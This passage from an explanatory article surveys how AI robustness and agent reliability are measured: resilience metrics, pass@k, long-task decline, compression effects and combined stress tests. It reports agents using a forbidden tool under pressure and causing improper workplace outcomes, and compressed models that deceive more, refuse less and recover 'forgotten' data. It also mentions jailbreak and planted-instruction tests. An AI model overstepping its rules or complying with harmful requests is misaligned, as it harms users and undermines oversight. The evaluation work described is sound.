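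Another objection is that the wording of the messages may imply permission to break the rules. In Sehwag and colleagues' test, a model may take an urgent order from an executive as authority to override written policy. The messages about weaker oversight go further, and the most intense describe the rules as almost entirely ambiguous and exempt the agent from accountability. The main safeguard against this reading is an explicit warning not to use the forbidden tool, which the models acknowledged when asked. Messages about time and resources also increased misuse, though they did not loosen the rules in this way.

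Jiang and Tang tried repeating the rules to two models, and it helped only one. Under high pressure, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 32.8% to 40.9%, while GPT-4o's fell from 54.5% to 51.1%. Unclear rules may therefore explain some of Qwen's violations but probably not GPT-4o's. In OpenAI's workplace tests, telling Sol when to ask for approval prevented more than half of its improper outcomes. OpenAI attributes much of the misconduct in its coding tasks to models' eagerness to finish and their assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

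The forced choice is a stronger reason not to treat the published rates as forecasts. Sehwag and colleagues made the safe tool fail because well-trained models rarely choose a harmful option in neutral conditions. A model could refuse, but each refusal brought a more insistent message. GPT-4o, for example, gave up at about half of all pressure levels and still used the forbidden tool in 46.1% of scenarios. A workplace that accepted the first refusal would probably see much less misuse.

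Forced choices don't explain all improper conduct, though. Every task in OpenAI's workplace tests could be completed safely, but Sol still caused an improper outcome in 18.8% of them when it had no rules on when to ask. OpenAI made those tasks difficult with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, not with deadlines or dwindling resources.

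## How can resilience be measured separately from peak accuracy?

No single number separates resilience from peak accuracy well. Most formulas compare a model's score under stress with its unstressed score, which favours models that scored low to begin with. A resilience figure is therefore useful only when reported alongside the model's unstressed accuracy.

### Six ways to score the same fall

Suppose three models take a test with four options per question, and an evaluator adds more and more irrelevant text to the questions. The table shows the share of questions each model answers correctly.

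| Model | No added text | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88% | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| B | 80% | 79% | 77% | 75% | 72% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be a model's accuracy without stress, *P*<sub>1</sub> its accuracy at the most severe stress level, and *g* the expected accuracy of random guessing, here 25%. Six common measures give these results.

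| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | *P*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub> | 45 points | 8 points | 0 points |
| Retained share | *P*<sub>1</sub> / *P*<sub>0</sub> | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Retained share, corrected for guessing | (*P*<sub>1</sub> − *g*) / (*P*<sub>0</sub> − *g*) | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Worst-case score | Lowest accuracy at any level | 45% | 72% | 30% |
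| Area under the degradation curve | Average height of the curve | 74% | 77% | 30% |
| Severity at which performance halves | First level where accuracy is at most *P*<sub>0</sub> / 2 | 4 | Not reached | Not reached |

The absolute drop is the easiest measure to interpret, but it depends heavily on the starting score. Model A could lose 65 points before it did no better than guessing, while Model C could lose only five.

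The retained share adjusts for the starting score, but it gives credit for lucky guesses. Correcting for guessing cuts A's share from 0.50 to 0.31, because 25 of its remaining 45 points could have come from guessing. The correction doesn't help with C, whose share stays at 1.00, and it makes C's result very unstable. On a 100-question test, C could easily drop from 30 correct answers to 26 by chance, which would cut its corrected share to 0.20.

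The worst-case score is the model's lowest score under any tested condition. Adding conditions can lower it but not raise it, so two worst-case scores are comparable only if they cover the same conditions. A stricter version counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every condition. If B scored 72% on each of three rewordings of the test, its strict score could be as high as 72%, if it missed the same questions each time, or as low as 16%, if it never missed the same question twice.

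The area under the curve uses every level, so one odd result affects it less, but it depends on the last level tested. B leads A over all four levels, but if the test had ended at level 2, A would have led by 87% to 79%.

The severity at which performance halves has the same units as the stress itself, such as tokens removed or errors added, which helps someone decide how much stress a system can take. It resembles the compute to 50% risk used for attacks. But it can't distinguish B from C, because neither score halves within the test.

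C is nearly useless, but it ranks first or joint first on every measure except the two that include accuracy directly. If evaluators publish *P*<sub>0</sub> and *P*<sub>1</sub> alongside any resilience score, readers won't be misled by this kind of ranking and can calculate most of the other measures themselves.

A model can be robust and still answer few questions correctly. In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024), Flan-T5-XXL answered 13% of a set of factual questions correctly, both before and after the researchers reworded them or added typing errors. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 37% to 33%. Flan-T5-XXL was more robust by the study's measure, but Llama still answered about two and a half times as many of the altered questions correctly.

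Ackerman and colleagues also criticise the performance drop rate (1 minus the retained share), which researchers often calculate separately for each question. It treats gains and losses unequally. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a gain of 700%. The rate is also undefined when the model gets the original question wrong and a reworded version right, so evaluators leave those cases out. If each original answer is scored as simply right or wrong, this excludes every improvement, and the average can reflect only losses.

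They propose Cohen's *h*, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*P*<sub>1</sub> − 2 arcsin √*P*<sub>0</sub>.

*h* avoids the arithmetic problems because it is defined for every pair of scores and gives a rise and an equal fall the same size with opposite signs. It still ranks C first in the worked example, where its values are −1.03 for A, −0.19 for B and 0 for C.

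### Doing better than the starting score predicts

Another approach is to compare each model with others that start at the same accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models that identify objects in photographs. They used 78 ordinary models, trained on the standard ImageNet collection without any special preparation, to fit a line that predicts accuracy on harder photographs from accuracy on the usual test. The line is straight once the accuracies are in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If *β*(*P*<sub>0</sub>) is the prediction for a model with unstressed accuracy *P*<sub>0</sub>, then

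effective robustness = *P*<sub>1</sub> − *β*(*P*<sub>0</sub>).

Suppose such a line predicts that models A, B and C, which start at 90%, 80% and 30%, will score 78%, 63% and 27% under the most severe stress in the worked example. Their effective robustness is then −33, +9 and +3 points. B ranks first, and C gains only 3 points for holding steady because the line predicts little decline for weak models.

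A straight line predicted models' accuracy on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test almost perfectly from their accuracy on the original. Models that did better on the new photographs were mostly more accurate in general, and most techniques meant to increase robustness gave no further improvement. The best exceptions had trained on far more data, and even they scored only one or two percentage points above the line.

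Effective robustness can improve while a model becomes less accurate under stress. Taori and colleagues tested models on short stretches of video and scored each model by its accuracy on the worst frame in each stretch. Adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line that predicts this score from standard accuracy. But among models with the same basic design, the adversarially trained ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the one without that training. The researchers therefore look for improvement in both effective robustness and accuracy under stress.

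The result also depends on which models define the line. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures from the web, lost 6 points on the new ImageNet photographs, while most models trained on ImageNet lost 12. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) traced this advantage almost entirely to CLIP's more varied training pictures.

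Part of the advantage may come from the choice of unstressed test. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the unstressed test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when that test was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on an unfamiliar unstressed test, which lowers the predicted stressed score it must exceed to look robust.

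Shi and colleagues solve this by predicting stressed accuracy from both unstressed tests together. In one comparison, this reduced the ImageNet models' average effective robustness from 3.9 points to 0.6. The method needs more tests and more reference models to cover more kinds of training data.

*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) found no clear common line across image models trained on widely different data. This is a serious problem for language models, whose developers rarely publish their training data.

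Effective robustness makes sense only when unstressed accuracy predicts stressed accuracy reasonably well, and for some stresses it may not. Across the six models in the earlier rescoring study of mathematics questions, the correlation between accuracy with unlimited tokens and accuracy under an 8,000-token cap is about −0.3. A line fitted to these results would predict that models with higher unlimited-token accuracy do slightly worse under the cap, but six models are too few to establish that trend.

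### Succeeding once or every time

Repeating a task is another kind of stress, even if nothing about the task changes. Evaluators use two measures with confusingly similar names. Pass@*k* is the probability that a model succeeds at least once in *k* tries, and pass^*k* is the probability that it succeeds every time. If every try has the same independent chance *p* of success, pass@*k* follows the earlier formula for repeated attacks, and

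pass^*k* = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.9 and eight tries, pass@8 is almost 100% and pass^8 is 43%. Pass@*k* suits work in which someone can check the results and keep a good one, while pass^*k* suits an agent that handles the same kind of request repeatedly without supervision.

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly on both measures.

| Hypothetical model | Single run | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
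|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the same 60 of 100 tasks every time | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on each task | 60% | 99% | 8% |

The first model is easier to use, because its owner can learn which tasks to give it.

Real models fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks in a single run but only 25% in all eight runs (pass^8). If every task had an independent 61% chance of success in each run, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time.

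Astra 6.2 showed the same pattern in the earlier test of office work. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its average success rate would have given a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 32%. The actual figures were 84% and 50%.

### What else makes an agent reliable?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers test how a system fails as well as how often. It uses twelve measures to assess four dimensions of reliability.

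| Dimension | Question | What the study measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Tool failures, changes in data formats and tools, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Match between confidence and success, ability to rank its successes above its failures, and a score combining the two |
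| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | How often it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

Each robustness measure is the retained share, capped at 1, so model C would score 1. Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p̂* − 1)<sup>2</sup> over all tasks, where *p̂* is the agent's success rate on a task over repeated runs. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and one that it solves half the time scores 0.

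Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench. They ran each task five times under normal conditions. They also gave the agents five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agents after they finished how confident they were.

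Overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over 24 months, despite large gains in accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers report safety separately because averaging it with the other scores could hide a rare disaster.

Some dimensions improved more than others. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates much better, and the newest models broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many did worse with reworded instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

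One weakness of the headline comparison is that most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so two-ninths of the overall score had little room to improve.

The reliability measures also depend more on accuracy than the study suggests. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent. As its chance of success on each task rises to 50%, its consistency falls to zero, then rises again as that chance approaches 100%. Progress on a hard benchmark could therefore temporarily lower an agent's consistency even as the agent becomes more useful. The combined predictability score also depends on accuracy. An agent that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% scores 0.91.

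Five runs also measure consistency only roughly. A task with a 50% chance of success has a true consistency of 0, but the estimate from five runs will be 0.2 on average, because successes and failures split unevenly by chance.

These problems make it hard to say exactly how far reliability lags behind accuracy, but the results show that accurate agents can give different outcomes when they repeat a task. The study used one harness per benchmark and a language model to judge safety violations.

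Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. An agent with 100% accuracy is consistent, but current agents are far from that accuracy on realistic work. Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time may need very different supervision if one misnames folders when it fails and the other deletes files.

Errors in a benchmark can also distort these measures. Earlier researchers found faults, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks. In the study, removing those tasks improved predictability for almost every agent. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

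### Does reliability fall on longer tasks?

Khanal and colleagues tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with three runs per task and 23,392 runs in all. The tasks would take a person anywhere from five minutes or less to two hours or more. Average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. The table shows six of the models, with the retained share calculated from their scores.

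| Model | Short tasks | Very long tasks | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 66.7% | 0.70 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 82.8% | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 34.3% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 54.5% | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 8.1% | 0.32 |

GLM-4.5 Air did best on short tasks but came fourth on very long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on short tasks but were 20 points apart on very long ones. Testing only short tasks would have missed both GLM-4.5 Air's drop in rank and the gap between the other two models.

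These scores are success rates for single runs, so they measure how accuracy falls with task length more directly than they measure inconsistency. The decline also depended on the type of work. With partial credit for completed parts of each task, the average score for software engineering fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest tasks, while the average for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent, so human working time is a poor measure of how much these tasks stress an agent.

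The study also summarises each model by the slope of its partial-credit score as tasks get longer. The slope has the same fault as the absolute drop. In a 19-task pilot, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B both had a slope of −0.03, although the smaller model's score fell from 0.34 to 0.20 and the larger model's from 0.82 to 0.76. Khanal and colleagues warn that a slope near zero can mean that a model performs poorly at every length.

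Another of their measures, the variance amplification factor, divides the variance of success on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones. The strongest models scored about 2.4 to 2.6 and the weakest 0.26, and the researchers call a high score a sign of capability. Most of this difference follows from accuracy alone, because the variance of a result that is either right or wrong is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 93.3% to 83.2%, which gives a ratio of 2.2, compared with the published 2.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives 0.31, compared with 0.26. The measure therefore adds little to the two success rates, and a high value is not a reason to choose a model.

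Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success falls faster on longer tasks than independent errors would predict. Their results clearly show a decline, but not an unusually fast one. If a long task is like four short ones in a row, a model that succeeds on short tasks at rate *p* should succeed on long ones at rate *p*<sup>4</sup>. By this calculation, Qwen3 30B should have scored 33% on long tasks, which take a person 30 to 120 minutes, but it scored 22%. However, eight of the ten models did better than predicted.

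### The same score from different answers

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. Compressed models are the best-studied case. Developers often quantize a model, or store its parameters with less precision, to save memory and money. Quantizing a 16-bit model to 4 bits rounds each parameter to one of 16 values and shrinks the model to about a quarter of its size.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six compression methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. The count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

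Gains and losses can cancel out even though a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. This happens because a model usually gives its correct answers a clear lead over the next option, while its wrong answers are often near ties that a small disturbance can reverse. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, one 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of the original's correct answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

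Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Compression changes 5% of the correct answers, which loses 30. It also changes 15% of the 400 wrong answers, and half of those 60 changes are to the correct option, which gains 30. The model still scores 600, but 60 answers have switched between correct and incorrect.

Flips matter to a user who depends on particular answers, and they may be a sign of wider damage. Dutta and colleagues found that copies with many flips did significantly worse in open-ended conversations, as judged by GPT-4. A resilience score calculated from totals can't show how many answers flipped. B's fall from 80% to 72% could mean that eight answers in every 100 became wrong, or that 18 became wrong and ten became right.

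Developers often report how far a compressed model has moved from the original as an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested 802 altered copies of 19 models and found that another measure, total variation, is easier to interpret. If the original gives token *v* a probability of *p*(*v*) and the copy gives it *q*(*v*), then

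total variation = ½ Σ<sub>*v*</sub> |*p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)|.

Total variation, averaged over a text, came close to the share of positions where the model's most likely token changed, with a typical ratio of 1.05. An average total variation of 0.05 therefore means about 5% of token choices changed. For small changes, the usual divergence grows with the square of the disturbance, so four times the divergence means only about twice as many changed choices. A changed token may still lead to an equally good answer, so neither measure replaces a test of accuracy.

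Compression can change some of a model's answers even when it does no measurable harm. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with 8-bit copies that predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well. The test gave each model a harmful request with the start of a compliant reply already written, and a judge recorded whether the model continued it. The judge's verdicts on the original and the copy differed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests for the three models, but the overall rate of harmful replies barely changed.

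Evaluators therefore need a baseline for flips. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a method from Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond those caused by restarting a model, running it on different software or processing requests in different batches.

### Can compression weaken safety without lowering quality?

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence from the exact system in use. Changing the model can make that evidence out of date. This matters in practice because many people run a compressed copy of a model whose developer tested only the original.

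*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites findings that compression can remove a model's safety behaviour while leaving it good at predicting text. It also cites a study in which compressed models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had trained the originals to forget. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), a 4-bit copy deceived more often and fulfilled more harmful requests, but still followed clear instructions well.

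*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and precision. It used BERTScore, which measures how closely a reply matches a reference text, as its quality score. In nine combinations, the quality score improved or fell by less than two points, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The table shows five of these nine.

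| Model | Compression method | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K, about 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the 11 copies made with GPTQ or AWQ, two widely used compression methods, had this problem. In copies made with Q4_K_M, another popular format of about four bits, the judged refusal rate changed by less than three points. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and language models judged the replies, so the exact figures may not apply to larger systems. BERTScore is also a crude measure of quality, and a broader test might have caught some of the damage.

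Compression can raise or lower a model's compliance with harmful requests. In Kaya's tests, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests when the reply had already begun, compared with 18.0% for the original. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a separate set of jailbreaks, compared with 45.0% for the original. The Llama copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its lower compliance isn't clearly an improvement.

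To find the cause, Kaya added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors to the original models. These shifted behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Scaling the real rounding errors up or down changed refusals roughly in proportion, and reversing their sign reversed the estimated effect. The pattern of the rounding errors therefore matters more than their size. Even at half their real size, the rounding errors lowered Llama's jailbreak compliance by 5.8 points but hardly affected how well it predicted text.

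## How should a test that combines limits and attacks be built?

A combined test should run the same tasks four ways: without stress, under the limit alone, under the attack alone, and under both. An evaluator who has only the result under both can't tell which stress hurt performance or whether each made the other worse. Few published tests do this for token limits and attacks, so most design lessons come from studies that combined other stresses.

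### From a question to a baseline

The design should start with the decision the result will inform. Suppose a company wants an agent to answer customers' emails, using at most 20,000 tokens on each, and worries that some emails will contain planted instructions. Its test should use that cap, the company's own harness and emails an outsider could really send. The score should be the share of emails the agent handles correctly on its first try. A government agency that wants to know what a criminal could get out of the same model would lift the cap, allow many tries and count any success.

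The tasks need outcomes that a program can check. For every run, the evaluator should record whether the agent finished the user's task, whether the attacker got the intended result, and how many tokens the agent used. If the test recorded only the attacker's failures, an agent that stopped work as soon as anything seemed wrong would get an excellent score without completing any tasks.

The next step is to measure an unstressed baseline, which should include a repeat of the same prompt. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models at the software company ServiceNow on office tasks such as summarising support chats. Their score falls when a changed prompt produces a reply that differs in both content and quality. The average score was 85.5 out of 100 after small edits to wording, spelling or punctuation.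 But it was only 94.3 when the identical prompt was sent twice, so 5.7 of the 14.5 missing points were lost without any edit.

The baseline also needs enough tasks. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 ordinary tasks from each of two benchmarks and on 12 altered versions of every task. On Toolathlon, which tests work with software tools, Hunyuan-3-High's score fell from 16.0% to 8.3%, a relative loss of 48%. But 16% is only four of the 25 tasks. If the model had solved three, the same altered score would have been a loss of 31%.

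With a baseline in place, the evaluator changes one thing at a time. Xu and colleagues removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced errors in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. On a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, changes to the procedures did the most harm. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request was by far the most damaging change. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the most damaging change for one kind of work will be the most damaging for another.

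The levels of a stress should include one that forces the model to work differently. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), which gives agents tools with prices, tested GPT-5.4 at three budgets. Only the tightest was too small to cover the more expensive way of doing the task.

A test should also check that the limit or attack took effect. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) asked models that read images to reason within 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Accuracy hardly changed, but neither did the length of the reasoning, so the result provides little evidence about what a real limit would do.

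### Do the harms add or multiply?

Suppose a model attempts tasks under each of two budgets, with and without an attack. A task counts as solved only if the model finishes it without being diverted.

| Budget | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens | 80% | 40% |
| 8,000 tokens | 60% | ? |

The smaller budget costs 20 points and the attack costs 40. If the harms add, the missing score is 80 − 20 − 40 = 20%. But the smaller budget can also be described as keeping three-quarters of the score, and the attack as keeping half. If the harms multiply, the missing score is 80 × ¾ × ½ = 30%. In symbols, with *P*<sub>0</sub> for the unstressed score and *P<sub>L</sub>* and *P<sub>A</sub>* for the scores under the limit and the attack, the two predictions are

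*P<sub>L</sub>* + *P<sub>A</sub>* − *P*<sub>0</sub> and *P<sub>L</sub>* × *P<sub>A</sub>* / *P*<sub>0</sub>.

A score of 30% would therefore exceed one rule's prediction and match the other's. A score of 10% would be below both predictions and good evidence that the stresses reinforce each other. A score of 40% would mean that the smaller budget did not lower the score further once the attack was present, perhaps because both stresses cause failures on the same difficult tasks.

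Multiplying the separate effects of the limit and the attack is usually a better starting assumption than adding them, because a task that has already failed for lack of tokens can't fail a second time. Adding can also predict a score below zero. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), which combined typing errors with the style of people writing in a second language, treats its additive measure as purely descriptive because scores have a floor and a ceiling.

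The rule used to predict the combined effect from the separate effects can change the conclusion. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that 85% of combined interventions in medical conversations did less harm than the sum of their separate effects, and took this as a sign that the harm from stacking interventions has a natural limit. But the combined effect of independent harms would also be smaller than their sum, so the finding is weak evidence that the models resist combinations.

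*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) used the multiplying rule. Five models each interviewed simulated patients in 85 cases and then gave a diagnosis. The patients could be difficult in one or two ways, such as inventing symptoms, withholding facts or dominating the conversation. The table shows some results for two models, with predictions calculated from the published scores.

| Model and patient's behaviour | Cooperative patient | First behaviour alone | Second behaviour alone | Both, predicted | Both, measured |
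|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, inventing and withholding | 82.4% | 63.5% | 74.1% | 57.1% | 47.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, inventing and withholding | 77.6% | 55.3% | 68.2% | 48.6% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.4, withholding and dominating | 82.4% | 74.1% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, withholding and dominating | 77.6% | 68.2% | 69.4% | 61.0% | 63.5% |

Averaged over the five models, all three pairs that included invented symptoms did more harm than predicted, while the other three pairs came close to the prediction. For example, one patient had a harmless form of vertigo brought on by moving the head. All five models diagnosed it when the patient only invented symptoms or only withheld facts. When the patient did both, four of the five instead diagnosed a temporary interruption of blood flow to the brain, because the withheld facts would have exposed the false story. But Gemini 3.1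 Pro scored 52.9% when patients both invented symptoms and withheld facts, slightly above the predicted 50.7%.

An unreliable baseline can make an interaction appear where none exists. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested every combination of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency on 164 programming problems. For one combination of all three, adding the separate effects predicted that GPT-4o-mini would score 85.4%, but it scored 73.2%. Jadhav and colleagues call the difference degradation, but the plain prompt had scored 73.8%, only one problem more. Requesting a structured format and claiming an emergency had each improved the score separately, and these gains did not add together when the instructions were combined.

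With three stresses, the additive prediction is the sum of the three single-stress scores minus twice the baseline, so a baseline that is three points too low by chance raises the prediction by six. The study ran each condition once. For o3-mini, the plain prompt scored 59.8% and every other version scored at least 77%, including one with a threat that someone would lose their job. When every change to a prompt helps that much, the most likely explanation is that something went wrong with the baseline.

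### A surface instead of a score

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines three stresses in a single design. Its results form a surface, *R*(*k*, *ε*, *λ*), which gives the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* runs of a task when the instructions are altered with intensity *ε* and the tools fail with intensity *λ*. The tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping.

The altered instructions describe the same task in different words or a different order, and at the stronger level they also contain irrelevant details or a correction partway through. To make tools fail, a program between the agent and each tool interferes with some of the calls, about 17.5% at the level tested. The agent may receive a time-out or a message that it has made too many requests, and it can get past either by trying again. Other faults are harder to notice, such as an incomplete reply,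 out-of-date information or a reply whose fields have changed.

The check uses only the state of the simulated system when the agent stops. In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger called Bob. The database holds a $500 flight and a $300 flight, and the agent passes if the cheaper one has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name. This method gives credit for any sequence of actions that works and doesn't need a language model as a judge. But as described, it would pass an agent that booked both flights, so a test of this kind should also look for changes that nobody asked for.

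Gupta tested only two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each with two agent designs. Each design attempted 20 tasks twice at every combination of three levels of altered instructions and two levels of tool faults, for 480 runs per model. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original instructions to 88.1% with the most heavily altered ones. A separate experiment introduced one kind of fault at a time. Agents succeeded least often with limits on the number of requests (75 of 80 runs) and most often with time-outs (79 of 80), but a difference of four runs is too small to rank the faults.

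Gupta's published results don't support the introduction's claim that success on a single run overstates reliability by 20% to 40%. In the comparison by type of work, travel and online shopping have the largest gap, with 87.5% for a single run and 75.0% for two in a row, an overstatement of 17%. Scheduling has no gap. A larger *k* would probably widen the gaps, but Gupta did not test one.

Readers also can't use the surface to tell whether the stresses reinforce each other. It shows 96.88% with no stress and 84.0% with altered instructions and tool faults together. Each point should come from 40 pairs of runs, which would make every value a multiple of 2.5%, but neither figure is. The first matches 155 successes in the 160 runs with the original instructions, half of which had tool faults. The design is worth copying, but a new version should publish the number of successes and runs at every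 point.

### Token limits and attacks on the same tasks

Very few studies vary a model's token budget and the attacks on it together. The closest are the two described earlier, by Zaremba and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, which varied the attack together with how long the model reasoned but did not cap all the tokens it read and wrote. Both mainly report whether the attack worked, but a customer also needs to know whether the model finished the job. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their reliability tests.

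Limits and attacks probably interact. When Xu and colleagues altered the tasks given to Hunyuan-3-High, its successful runs used 73% more tokens on average, although the median hardly changed. A few very long runs account for the increase, and a tight token cap would turn some of them into failures. Testing altered inputs under a generous budget would miss this effect, as would testing the cap on clean inputs.

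### The same disturbances for everyone, or each model's own limit?

The ServiceNow suite gives every model the same disturbances. This suits a company considering a specific change, such as asking for replies in another file format. Ministral 3 8B came third overall, with 89.4, but scored only 58.0 when asked for the YAML format. Fixed disturbances also make it easy to compare a model with its successor. But strong models may pass nearly everything and weak ones almost nothing, which makes it hard to rank the models within either group.

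Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose searching for the items that a given model passes about half the time. They call this Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. It covers refusing harmful requests, accepting harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and resisting pressure to agree with a user who is wrong. The method places models and items on one scale, using a standard formula from educational testing:

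Pr(pass) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *β*)</sup>),

where *θ* is the model's ability and *β* is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model passes half the time. The information an item gives about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of passing, so an item at 50% is worth about five items at 95%.

Wang and colleagues ran nine reference models 40 times on each item to set its difficulty. They kept only the items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. A new model first takes items from this bank. If it is stronger or weaker than all nine reference models, a search program combines basic requests with features that make them harder, and favours combinations that the new model passes about half the time. The reference models then attempt the new items, which puts those items on the same scale as the bank.

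Adding items can narrow the gap between a quick estimate of a model's ability, made from a few items, and the estimate from the whole bank, but it doesn't always. Falcon-H1R-7B was far above the reference models at refusing harmful requests, and its quick estimate was 4.91, compared with 3.60 from the whole bank. With the new items, the two estimates were 3.12 and 3.28. For phi-4, the gap hardly changed.

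A single scale also assumes that items rank in roughly the same order of difficulty for every model. For one reference model, the search chose requests that the model seemed to refuse about half the time, but the scale predicted that it would refuse them 83% of the time. A model with an unusual weakness can therefore get a misleading position on the scale. Items that a model passes half the time help locate its ability, but they don't measure how well it will withstand an adaptive attacker or how often it will make a rare, serious mistake.

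### How a test can create its own results

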